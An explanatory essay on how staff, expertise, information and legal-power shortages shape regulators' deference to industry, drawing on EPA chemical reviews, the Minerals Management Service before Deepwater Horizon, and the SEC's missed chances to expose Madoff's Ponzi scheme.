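# Under-resourced regulators and deference to the firms they oversee

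## Licences, inspections and what a shortage of staff can do to them

Regulators are public bodies that check whether firms' products, plants and conduct meet the law, and most have far fewer people than the industries they check. How much they can check depends on their capacity, meaning the staff, skill, money, access and legal power they have to test what firms tell them. When capacity runs short, a regulator can approve applications with little scrutiny, delay them or reject them. Governments now ask small offices to review the most capable AI models, and some proposals would require a licence for release, so it matters which of these responses understaffing tends to produce.

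In the best-known regulatory failures, the regulator was too lenient. The Minerals Management Service relied on oil companies' assurances before the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission looked into Bernard Madoff more than once and missed the fraud. These cases are famous because they ended in an explosion and a financial collapse. A three-year delay in approving a safe product causes no such event to investigate, so a list of disasters cannot show how often a shortage of staff leads to delay instead.

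### Three jobs and two kinds of mistake

Under a licensing regime, a firm may not build, sell or release something until a public body has approved it. If the body falls behind, applications build up, and every firm waiting for a decision is losing money and knows whom to complain to.

Inspecting existing operations differs from licensing because nobody is waiting for the result. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years. It had 799 of these reviews due by the end of fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 top management challenges include meeting statutory requirements*, and the backlog was preventing it from reassessing older products. Those products stay on sale in the meantime. A staff shortage is even harder to see from outside in the third job, investigating complaints, because an agency that closes a tip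 after two phone calls may leave only a closed file.

In any of these jobs, a regulator can wrongly approve something dangerous or wrongly refuse something safe. Delay does not fit neatly into either category. It amounts to a temporary refusal when the product is safe, but it also protects the public from dangerous products without the regulator having to justify keeping them off the market.

### What happens if nobody decides

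Every approval system has a default rule that determines whether a product goes ahead or waits if the regulator does nothing. A New Hampshire statute, *N.H. Rev. Stat. § 541-A:29-a*, treats an application as approved once the agency misses its deadline. Vermont has a similar rule for zoning boards that take more than 45 days to issue a decision. The law firm Downs Rachlin Martin, in *Does a town's delay in issuing a decision mean the zoning permit*, says the rule was meant to address indecision and deliberate inaction, but that courts seldom grant automatic approval. Under Australian planning law, by contrast, silence counts as refusal. Mondaq's *Deemed refusal after 40 business days* explains that the applicant can then take the proposal to a court, which decides it afresh on its merits.

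*EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal agencies for Congress, examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Before 2016, a company that wanted to make a new chemical sent EPA a notice and could start production after 90 days unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA made formal determinations on only about a fifth of submissions. In 2016 Congress reversed the default, and since then no one has been allowed to make a new chemical until EPA has ruled on its risk.

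At the time, the agency finished fewer than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days in a typical year. Depending on the year, between 53 and 90 percent took more than six months. One in ten notices received in 2018 was still open in May 2022. EPA officials told the auditors that they had not technically missed the deadline, because in almost every case the company had agreed to pause the review period. The queue has hardly changed in size since. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts it at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, compared with 584 in January.

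The change in 2016 is an imperfect natural experiment in how the default affects the decisions of a thinly staffed office. The 2016 law also gave EPA much more to do, while its appropriations stayed roughly level for six years, so the office was shorter of capacity after the change than before it. And the four-fifths of older notices without a formal determination may still have been read, since a reviewer could look at a file, see nothing alarming and let the clock run out. The history does establish that the default determined who bore the burden of an unfinished review, and that the 2016 law shifted this burden from whoever was exposed to the chemical to the manufacturer.

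The older default still applies to chemicals already on the market. EPA missed its deadline on nine of the first ten risk evaluations that the 2016 law required, and an environmental group pointed out to GAO that such chemicals remain in use without new restrictions until the work is finished. In October 2020 a reorganisation moved about 15 percent of the new-chemicals reviewers to existing chemicals. Moving staff this way can speed up restrictions on harmful existing chemicals, but it risks delaying safe new ones. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, in which case a slow review prolongs exposure to something worse. The argument is self-interested but may well be right for particular products.

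### Four kinds of shortage

"Under-resourced" covers at least four conditions, and EPA's chemicals office has suffered from all of them.

The office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff in fiscal 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. It also lacked expertise. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors, and no review can finish without these specialists. Information was short too, because manufacturers often sent data late or left it out. The office examined 94 reviews in which this had happened and found that staff sometimes had to redo the same risk assessment several times, which added months. Before 2016 the office also lacked authority, since it could stop a chemical only by finding that it posed an unreasonable risk and acting on that finding within the 90-day review period.

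An agency can lack staff, expertise, information or legal power, and fixing one shortage does not fix the others. If EPA had filled its 69 vacant posts with project managers, it would still have had only two people able to judge harm to human health. If it had hired toxicologists instead, they would still have lacked exposure data that only the manufacturer held. Even if the office had had plenty of toxicologists and complete files, the old law could have let a doubtful chemical go into production on day 91. An agency with sweeping legal powers may also have nobody free to use them. With more money, an agency can add staff fairly quickly, but building expertise takes longer. EPA officials said that new recruits had to work beside senior staff for a substantial time before they could review chemicals alone, so hiring at first takes up the time of the people who are already scarce.

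GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) draws on interviews with 19 manufacturers, a sample too small to generalise from. Sixteen reported delays, which they attributed both to too few staff and to reviewers who did not know enough.

Information may be the hardest of the four to buy. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty models a field in which the firm has almost all the knowledge about the effects of policy. The agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself, so it depends heavily on the industry it oversees.

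### Deference and capture

Deference means accepting a firm's account, test results or judgement without checking it independently. Some deference is unavoidable, since no agency repeats every test. It becomes rubber-stamping when the agency approves applications routinely and its review almost never changes the outcome. When this comes to light after an accident, people usually attribute it to regulatory capture, meaning that the industry has taken over its regulator.

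In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce. An industry with political influence prefers rules that keep competitors out, because new firms would soon arrive to share any cash subsidy. In return, it gives political parties votes and resources. Voters do not stop the bargain because each loses too little to make it worth finding out about. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, and the lorry weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where railways ran short hauls and so were most threatened by lorries.

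Capture of this sort leads an agency to wrongly refuse would-be competitors, which is nearly the opposite of letting a dangerous oil well through. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists his famous line about industries acquiring regulation as an overclaim.

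A stricter test comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong;
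- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Benefit to the industry does not prove that a regulator has been captured, because drift, coincidence or mistakes can produce the same benefit. Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* uses the term "corrosive capture" for the kind that matters most for safety, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. Capture in this account comes in degrees, and a weakly captured agency can still do the public more good than no agency at all.

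Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high bar may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are currently far more common. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would reverse the burden of proof and presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated firms propose. This presumption is attractive because firms rarely write down an intention to subvert their regulator, but it can't distinguish capture from a shortage of staff. An agency with nobody to draft its own technical standard will adopt the industry's, year after year, and so will a captured agency. In both cases, official documents repeat the firm's wording, penalties are few, and approvals track what applicants asked for. The understaffed agency may even meet the first two parts of the Carpenter and Moss test, so only evidence about what the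 industry did can separate the two cases.

The Minerals Management Service became known for capture partly through reports of gifts and sexual relationships with industry staff. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) describes research by the political scientist Christopher Carrigan, who found that most of the misconduct occurred in the unit that collected royalties, far from the offices that regulated drilling. Capture and a shortage of staff can also both explain a regulator's deference. If an industry successfully lobbies to keep its regulator's budget small, the shortage is the means of capture, which the definition of capture allows.

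Regulators may also defer to firms without being bribed by them or sympathising with them. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models a regulator who should be tough with a firm if its costs are low and generous if they are high. The firm knows its costs, but the regulator has only an estimate, which is more reliable if she is able. She wants both to decide well and to have her peers think her able. The firm lets it be known that it will protest publicly against any wrongly tough decision and keep quiet about wrongly generous ones.

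In a made-up example, half of all regulators are able and read costs correctly nine times in ten, the rest manage six in ten, and onlookers assume that every regulator acts on her estimate. A tough decision that draws no protest must have been right, so it raises the onlookers' belief that the regulator is able from 50 to 60 percent. A tough decision that draws a protest cuts it to 20 percent. A generous decision leaves it at 50 percent, because nobody learns whether it was correct. If an able regulator thinks costs are low and is tough, she can expect that belief to average 56 percent. A less able one can expect 44 percent, so being generous is better for her reputation. Less able regulators can't all be generous all the time, because toughness alone would then mark a regulator as able and they would start to imitate it. In equilibrium they mix the two. Regulators who are honest but know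 too little are therefore biased towards generosity.

Leaver tested this on American state commissions that set electricity prices. If firms were buying regulators, long terms of office should make commissions less likely to reopen prices when costs fall, because a long-serving official is a better investment. If fear of protest were the cause, long terms should make them more likely to. The data contradicted the first prediction and fitted the second, and each extra year in office was associated with household bills about $20 a year lower. Short terms and bans on later industry jobs are the standard remedies for capture, but where the cause is fear of protest, short terms could make the problem worse. However, an overly generous electricity price only costs people money and few will ever notice it, whereas a firm cannot keep an oil well blowout quiet.

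### What to look for in a case

Knowing who held the information and which default rule applied helps a great deal in distinguishing these explanations. If the regulator could have obtained the information but did not ask for it, lack of access is a poor excuse, and the explanations to examine are expertise, habit or influence. The default rule matters because an overloaded office lets applications through unexamined if they are approved automatically after a deadline, but keeps applicants waiting if they need its explicit approval.

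The last factor is who gets blamed for delay and who gets blamed for disaster. Manufacturers of new chemicals can calculate what a late decision costs them, and they have a trade association to help. Testifying to Congress for the American Chemistry Council in January 2026, White (2026) said that more than 90 percent of EPA's active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline and over 60 percent had passed a year. That month House Republicans published a draft bill that would make it harder for the agency to ask for more time, according to *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026). Someone who falls ill twenty years after working with a badly reviewed solvent may never connect the two, and no reviewer will have to answer for it. Responsibility for an oil well blowout is easier to trace because the blowout has a known date, a company that ran the well and an official who approved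 the permit.

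## The Minerals Management Service and offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's newly drilled Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig above, the Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Interior Department, had approved BP's plans for the well.

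The department had set up MMS in 1982, with the support of Congress, to take revenue more seriously than the US Geological Survey had. Critics accused the Survey of neglecting oil and gas payments in favour of science, according to The Regulatory Review. The new agency collected what companies owed the government and policed the safety of their offshore wells. Denver Post reporters Jaffe and Olinger (2010) described it as torn from the start between regulating the industry and befriending it.

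Ten days after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar appointed three senior officials to review offshore oversight. Their report, the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), quotes a consultant's 2007 finding that offshore leasing had grown by 200 percent and oil production by 185 percent since 1982, while staffing had fallen by 36 percent since 1983.

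Leasing and production are rough measures of a regulator's workload, because production can rise without any increase in the number of platforms. Over the decade to 2009, the number of production facilities in the Gulf fell from just under 3,400 to about 3,100, and the number of drilling rigs fell from about 200 to about 100. But the share of rigs working in deep water, where wells are harder to assess, nearly doubled to 37 percent. The shortage is clearer in the work of particular offices.

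### The permit desk in New Orleans

An operator, the company that runs a well, needed approval from MMS before drilling the well and again before modifying it. Engineers in five district offices around the Gulf read the applications. Since operators had to wait for an answer, an overloaded office built up a backlog. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) describes a large backlog that investigators found in New Orleans.

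Applications to modify wells in that district rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009. The rise began when hurricanes damaged wells that operators then had to repair or permanently plug. Operators also seem to have started plugging vulnerable wells in advance. One agency employee estimated that plugging an intact well cost $100,000, compared with $10 million to $15 million for a damaged one. By the summer of 2010, the district was receiving ten more applications a week than it could process. The engineer mainly responsible for them estimated the backlog at two months' work, or about 400 applications. The office had extended that engineer's workday by an hour and added weekend work, which left no time for training or leave.

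Part of the backlog arose because staff examined applications more closely after the blowout. Exploration plans, which come before drilling permits, slowed in the same way. Two Louisiana Republicans questioned Michael Bromwich, who ran the agency after the disaster, about slow permits at a congressional committee hearing. He said the agency had taken an average of 37 days to accept a plan as complete before the crisis, 83 days during it, and 34 by the time he testified, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government*.

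Rigs work around the clock, so the district offices kept engineers on call at night. The New Orleans office took 15 to 20 night calls a week. Security rules barred the on-call engineers from opening the permit database at home, and one described writing down the details and making an educated guess without a technical drawing.

Some operators called one district after another until an engineer agreed. The investigators describe a case from the suspension of drilling after the blowout, in which the New Orleans office told an operator to wait and the Houma office then said yes. The New Orleans office refused again, but the operator went ahead, and the agency shut the facility down the next day. Calling several engineers makes a wrong approval much more likely. If each of five engineers independently had a one-in-five chance of wrongly agreeing, an operator willing to try them all would get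 a yes about two times in three.

The Inspector General's team also examined exceptions to the safety rules. Of the 3,370 drilling applications the Gulf region had approved since 2005, 675 included at least one exception, and the region had granted 2,414 exceptions in all. Operators were supposed to justify each request. In the selection the investigators read, some requests were based on industry standards or a real hazard, while others came with no justification. Several exceptions allowed operators to test their blind shear rams every 14 days instead of every 7. These rams are part of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of a well, and in an emergency they cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. The investigators could not tell whether the operators needed the longer interval or just found it convenient.

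Even so, the Inspector General found no evidence that the heavier workload had led staff to approve applications improperly, and warned only that tiredness and pressure for speed made mistakes more likely. This finding carries some weight because Salazar had asked the team to look for deficiencies. But the team had only nine weeks for its fieldwork, and where an operator gave no reason for an exception, nobody could judge afterwards whether the approval was sound. These unexplained exceptions were also in applications to drill, whereas the backlog consisted of applications to modify wells, so the figures do not link the exceptions to the backlog. They do show that overload caused delay, since the engineers had left 400 applications waiting rather than approve them without proper review.

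### How MMS reviewed the Macondo well

The New Orleans office also handled Macondo. Its one drilling engineer reviewed 25 to 30 percent of all permits for the Gulf, or several hundred a year. These details come from the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written by the lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, President Obama's inquiry into the disaster.

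BP submitted more than ten permit applications for Macondo. In the last, on 16 April, it asked for an exception to the rules for temporarily sealing the well, which it was about to do so that the rig could leave. The rules required a plug whose top was no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP explained in 40 words why it wanted to put a cement plug 3,000 feet down, and MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes.

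Before granting the request, the official spoke to BP and learned that the company needed the deep plug to make room for a lockdown sleeve, a fitting that holds the top of the well's inner pipe in place. He thought installing the sleeve at that stage was a good idea but admitted that he had no training or expertise in how to do so. Nobody at MMS considered whether the crew should take further precautions before replacing the heavy drilling mud in the well with seawater, or whether BP could have fitted the sleeve some other way.

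An application to modify a well could therefore take 90 minutes or two months in the same office. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the backlog had grown since the blowout and consisted of work on producing wells, which a different engineer handled. But many operators spend $500,000 to $1 million a day running a facility, so they press hardest for an answer when a rig is waiting. If the office gave those requests priority, it did some of its quickest reviews on some of the most dangerous work it oversaw.

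MMS staff told the National Commission's lawyers that they rarely questioned anything in an application. Operators had to submit charts predicting underground pressures, but the agency did not review the data in them. BP's applications of 14 and 15 April contained obvious errors. One gave the width of the well's final steel lining as 7 inches on one page and 9 inches on another. BP usually corrected such mistakes itself, and the agency seems to have missed some of them entirely.

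This comes close to rubber-stamping, although reviewers did sometimes refuse. On 10 March they turned down BP's request to postpone a scheduled test of the blowout preventer. They were firmest when they had a written rule to apply. Several staff noticed risks in the well's design but did not suggest changes, because they saw their job as checking compliance with specific requirements. One said he might be blamed if he recommended a design and it caused problems.

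### Rules that MMS had never written

Even with more reviewers, MMS would have had few relevant rules to apply. It used mostly the same regulations for deep and shallow wells, and it did not require a negative-pressure test, the check that should have revealed the danger at Macondo. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock and watches for inflow, which means the well is leaking. BP had told MMS that it would do the test, and it did so on 20 April. The readings showed a leak, but BP's supervisors on the rig accepted an implausible explanation from the drilling crew and carried on.

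The rules also did not require operators to test the cement mix or report the results, and they did not mention foamed cement, the kind that failed at Macondo. Staff routinely enforced only one cement requirement, that the cement extend at least 500 feet above the highest layer containing oil or gas. BP's applications gave the height of the cement but not of that layer, so even this requirement would have been difficult to check.

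The National Commission found that MMS had failed to keep its technical rules up to date as drilling technology changed, and that it lacked the resources, training and petroleum engineering experience to ensure safe drilling. A shortage of skilled staff can therefore weaken oversight without producing a backlog, because rules the agency never thought to write don't count as pending work.

Still, the agency introduced an interim rule on negative-pressure tests within a year of the blowout, which suggests it could have done so earlier if someone had made it a priority. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012), narrowed the requirement from all wells to those with a blowout preventer on the seabed or a similar seabed arrangement for suspending the well.

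The Commission's main report said that responsibility for the gaps was "best not assigned to MMS alone" (reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011). The Commission's lawyers traced all the technical failures to poor management by BP and its contractors. They also wrote that having more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout, so Macondo offers only limited evidence about staffing. An inspector on board would have had no MMS standard for judging the test that the crew misread.

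### Inspections in the Gulf and the Pacific

The law required MMS to inspect every offshore facility at least once a year and also to make unannounced visits. The same law applied to its Gulf and Pacific regions, but they had very different numbers of staff. The table uses figures from the Inspector General, mostly for 2009.

| | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
| Production facilities | about 3,000 | 23 |
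| Facilities per inspector | about 55 | about 5 |
| Production inspections per facility in a year | about 1 | about 8 |
| Share of inspections that were unannounced | under 3% | 92% |
| Share of inspections by one person working alone | 41% | 86% |

In the Pacific, inspectors made a partial, unannounced inspection of every facility every other month, in addition to the full annual one. In the Gulf, MMS no longer inspected every facility every year. Two district offices visited facilities they considered low-risk only every other year. MMS meant to rely on operators to inspect these facilities in the years between, but it never required them to send in the results. Three offices saved time by testing a sample of a facility's safety devices instead of all of them.

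The Minerals Management Service was supposed to inspect each drilling rig every month, although nobody could find the policy in writing. With about 100 rigs operating in the Gulf, that would have meant some 1,200 inspections a year, but the region carried out 561.

Staffing is the obvious explanation for the difference in how often inspectors came, but it explains the difference in unannounced visits less well, because a surprise inspection takes no more people than an announced one. Hiring more inspectors would not have changed the rules and arrangements that gave operators advance notice. Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some Gulf facilities, helicopter pilots had to call ahead before landing, and MMS had special notification arrangements with certain companies.

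The regions differed in other ways too. The Pacific had a written inspection manual, for example, and the Gulf did not. The Pacific also had only five inspectors, so its figures could reflect the habits of one supervisor. The comparison supports the claim that short-staffed offices inspect less often and less thoroughly, but it didn't test whether Pacific platforms had fewer accidents as a result, so it can't show how much harm followed.

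The Pacific region had ten times as many inspectors per facility, but it was also understaffed in some respects. Its employees had too little time to study the region's oil fields themselves, so they relied on the operators' interpretations. This is one of the clearest examples in either Interior report of a shortage leading directly to deference.

### Training, pressure and penalties

MMS had no formal training programme for inspectors. New recruits learned from older colleagues or on courses that the industry provided, and only 39 percent of the inspectors who answered a survey thought they had enough training. Some said they depended on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The Bureau of Land Management, which inspects oil and gas operations on land for the same department, had a certification course that could take more than a year. One offshore inspector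 who took it said they had "learned more in that 1 year than in 9 years with MMS".

Inspectors also faced pressure not to record violations. Workers would mention a bonus they were about to lose, or a sick wife. The Oversight Board heard that one inspector issued several violation notices on his first day on a platform, and that the company had telephoned to complain about his behaviour before he got back to the office. Another inspector arrived at a facility to find that the operator had flown in the inspector's brother to act as its compliance officer. He refused to inspect the facility with his brother there.

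Inspectors who issued many notices said they came under more pressure than those who issued few, often with little support from their managers. Leaver's model of regulators who fear protest predicts this kind of trouble. The inspectors had reasons to present their own conduct well, but these accounts came up repeatedly in interviews.

When inspectors did record violations, the consequences were usually small. In 2009 they issued 2,298 notices, and the agency referred 87 of them for possible fines. The law capped fines at $35,000 per violation per day, while running a facility cost a company at least half a million dollars a day. MMS collected $919,000 in fines that year, about what a larger facility loses by shutting for one day. The agency could also order a facility to shut down, which was the penalty operators had most reason to fear, and it did so 121 times in 2009.

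Hiring more staff might have increased referrals, because inspectors had to build each case themselves on top of their normal work, and the process could take almost a year. It would not have raised the cap, which the agency reviewed at least every three years and had to adjust for rises in consumer prices. The 2009 review left the cap unchanged.

### Whether the industry had captured MMS

After the spill, many observers concluded that the oil industry had captured its regulator, MMS. In *Captured by Disaster?*, Carrigan (2014) accepts that the agency looks at first like perhaps the clearest recent case of capture. But he objects that most commentators focused on why the industry had captured the agency, and gave much less thought to how far it had done so and whether capture explained the spill.

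Carrigan disputes the popular explanation that collecting revenue from drilling had corrupted the agency's work on safety. He notes that most of the scandals arose in the separate revenue unit. He also points out that the revenue and safety staff had trouble sharing data on oil production, which suggests to him that regulation, if anything, got in the way of revenue collection. Finally, he argues that Congress would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been undermining safety, and that its oversight had concentrated on revenue collection for years. This last argument is weaker, because if Congress paid little attention to safety, it was badly placed to notice problems with it.

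Carrigan argues that commentators gave too little weight to pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce more energy. He adds that the agency's budget favoured revenue collection over regulation. Drawing on an interview with Chris Oynes, a former head of the agency's Gulf office, *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that MMS issued permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf states expected it to. Bromwich told the House committee that the agency had been "starved for resources" throughout its 28 years.

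Political pressure does not rule out capture, since the oil industry could have been lobbying the same politicians. Proving capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition would require evidence that the industry's own actions had weakened the rules or kept the budget low. The stories of companies pressuring inspectors are evidence of intent, and they concern the safety staff, so Carrigan's point about the revenue unit does not apply to them. But pressure on inspectors at a platform does not explain why MMS had no rule on negative-pressure tests. Too few experts and too little political interest in safety could explain the missing rule without any bad faith by agency staff.

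### The split of 2010 and the merger of 2026

Salazar blamed the agency's structure. On 19 May 2010 he ordered it split up, saying it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety. A third office collected the revenue.

Carrigan doubted that this would do much to prevent another spill. Separating an agency's functions may reduce conflict between its goals, but it also makes the work harder to coordinate, and MMS had already struggled to pass information between its offices. His research did find that agencies that combine regulation with other functions perform worse on average, though he thinks this may be because they are complicated to run. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he still warned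 against the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster.

On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Democrats and environmentalists said the merger reversed key reforms made after Deepwater Horizon, and people who had investigated offshore regulation at the time warned that it could harm safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

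Two days before Burgum signed, senior Democrats in Congress had asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate. They feared that the department was "collapsing the firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026). They worry that managers who are responsible for the pace of leasing will also control the people who can stop work on a rig.

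Burgum's order describes the merger as reuniting two bureaus that used to be one. Carrigan's work offers a more substantial argument for it, that people who lease an area, review its environmental risks and inspect its wells need one another's information. This argument fits the merger less well than it fit MMS, the agency he was defending, because MMS kept revenue and regulation in separate units, whereas the 2026 order joins leasing to safety. How much protection is lost will depend on whether safety staff keep their own managers and budget inside the new agency.

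Neither reorganisation by itself provides more engineers to read permits or more inspectors to visit platforms. The new agency is also responsible for minerals other than oil and gas on the federal seabed, as Smith (2026) explains in *Critical minerals management on the federal seabed*. Schuler (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale* that, within a week of the merger, the agency had published a proposed notice for the country's first offshore sale of critical mineral leases. Work on the sale must have begun under the old bureaus, so the timing is weak evidence of the merger's effects. But if seabed mining goes ahead, the agency will have to oversee a second industry, with equipment that its inspectors have never seen in use.

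## The Securities and Exchange Commission and Bernard Madoff

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the US securities markets, relied on Bernard Madoff much as offshore inspectors sometimes relied on oil companies to explain the equipment they were inspecting. Madoff was a New York stockbroker running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays investors supposed profits with money from later investors. The fraudster invests little or none of the money, so the scheme collapses when withdrawals exceed new deposits.

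Madoff's firm had a well-known and apparently legitimate business buying and selling shares for other brokers. He also managed money, much of it from feeder funds, which collect cash from their own investors and pass it to another manager. He said he used a strategy called a split-strike conversion, in which he bought shares in large companies and used options, contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price, to limit both losses and gains.

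The Commission had the power to test that story. It could examine the firm's books, question Madoff under oath and ask outside bodies to confirm his trades. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps records of the shares each brokerage holds, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulator, collected data on their trading.

Madoff confessed in December 2008. Within days the Commission's chairman asked its inspector general, H. David Kotz, to find out why staff had dismissed earlier warnings. The SEC Office of Inspector General published its findings in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), a report of more than 450 pages. Kotz told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations.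 No one had ever verified Madoff's trading through an independent third party.

### The associate's customers, 1992

The first complaint concerned an unregistered investment company that offered "special" customers high, steady returns on investments it described as "100%" safe. SEC staff suspected a Ponzi scheme. They learned that the company, run by an associate of Madoff, placed all its money with him, and that he claimed to have gone years without a loss.

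The Commission investigated the associate and made sure his customers got their money back. It did not investigate Madoff, and staff seem not to have considered that he might have taken the money for the repayments from his other clients. In a brief examination of his firm, staff looked at depository records, but they got the copies from Madoff. Kotz saw "an excellent chance" that asking the Depository Trust Company directly would have exposed the fraud that year.

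### Two examinations at once, 2004 and 2005

The second complaint came from Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, who wrote to the Commission in 2000 and again in 2001. In 2001 two financial publications also ran articles on how Madoff's returns could be so consistent. The head of the examinations office seems to have thought one of these articles warranted an examination, but the office did not open one.

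In May 2003 a hedge fund manager whom staff considered highly credible sent a third complaint, questioning whether Madoff could be trading as many options as he claimed. The examinations office in Washington did not act until six months later, when another tip suggested front-running, in which a broker trades for himself just ahead of a customer's large order. The team looked only for front-running because that was what it knew how to examine, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), a follow-up by outside consultants.

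Madoff often claimed that he merely carried out his clients' orders. His firm's paperwork gave him discretion over their trades. The examiners had a list of clients they could have called to check, but they called none of them. In December 2003 they drafted a letter asking NASD for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. Managers then moved the team to a review of mutual funds and never sent it back to finish, so the examination ended without a closing report.

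The Commission came across the fourth complaint in April 2004, when examiners from its New York office were on a routine visit to another investment firm. *How they failed to catch Madoff* (Stewart, 2011) identifies the firm as Renaissance Technologies. The examiners found internal emails explaining step by step why Madoff's account of his options trading could not be true: the exchanges did not handle enough options, and he could not have found anyone to take the other side of so many private contracts.

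The New York office waited eight months for a particular examiner who understood options. Its team then also concentrated on front-running and a related abuse in which a broker gives the best trades to favoured accounts. Madoff told the examiners that he had stopped using options after January 2004, and they dropped the subject. He said he had no advisory clients, then four, and later "closer to 15".

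Madoff also said he traded in Europe before the New York market opened and that Barclays settled those trades. The examiners' assistant director wrote to Barclays, which replied that Madoff had recently opened an account but that it showed no recent transactions. The bank added that its British affiliate had a relationship with a Madoff company. The examiners testified that they never saw this reply, and nobody contacted the affiliate. When the examiners asked to visit the feeder funds, their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money from Madoff.

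Neither SEC office knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it to the New York team in May 2005. New York decided that he was not front-running and closed its examination. One examiner suspected, without any analysis, that Madoff was timing the market with information about European orders. The supervisor later admitted that the team had never found out how Madoff made his returns.

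### Markopolos and the investigation of 2005–2006

In October 2005 Markopolos tried again with a document titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". It listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns, an unrealistic volume of options and Madoff's secrecy. Of the two explanations he offered, Markopolos called front-running unlikely and a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

Markopolos had been sending versions of this analysis to the Commission's Boston office. He complained in an email that the office passed them to New York each time (Markopolos, 2009, *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*). This time the enforcement division, whose lawyers can bring charges, opened an investigation.

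The case went to Simona Suh, a staff attorney who told the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that she had not done many investigations and had never worked on a Ponzi scheme. She got the case because her manager knew she had time. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes an email in which Meaghan Cheung, a more senior colleague, wrote that she had "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". The Boston office told Cheung that some of Markopolos's earlier tips had produced very good cases and others had come to nothing.

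Markopolos offered to travel to New York at a week's notice. Cheung spoke to him by telephone, but Suh did not think Cheung had met him. Suh asked whether they should contact the people named in his document, and Cheung said no. Suh had reservations because Markopolos was an outsider who had inferred the fraud from returns that looked too good to be true. That would have been a serious weakness in court, but an investigation can start from an inference, and this one was easy to test.

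The earlier examinations made the complaint look less urgent. An official in the New York examinations office wrote that it raised "basically some of the same issues we investigated". His examiners had investigated front-running, which Markopolos thought unlikely. Suh learned that the examiners had not focused on a Ponzi scheme, but nobody told her about the 1992 investigation, which had focused on one.

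The investigators questioned Madoff under oath in May 2006 and asked for his DTC account number. He gave it to them, thinking it was "the end game", according to the Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, and was astonished when nobody followed up. The staff also drafted a letter to the European institutions that supposedly traded with him, but decided not to send it. They spent most of their effort on whether he should register as an investment adviser, which they made him do in 2006, and on whether his feeder funds had told investors enough.

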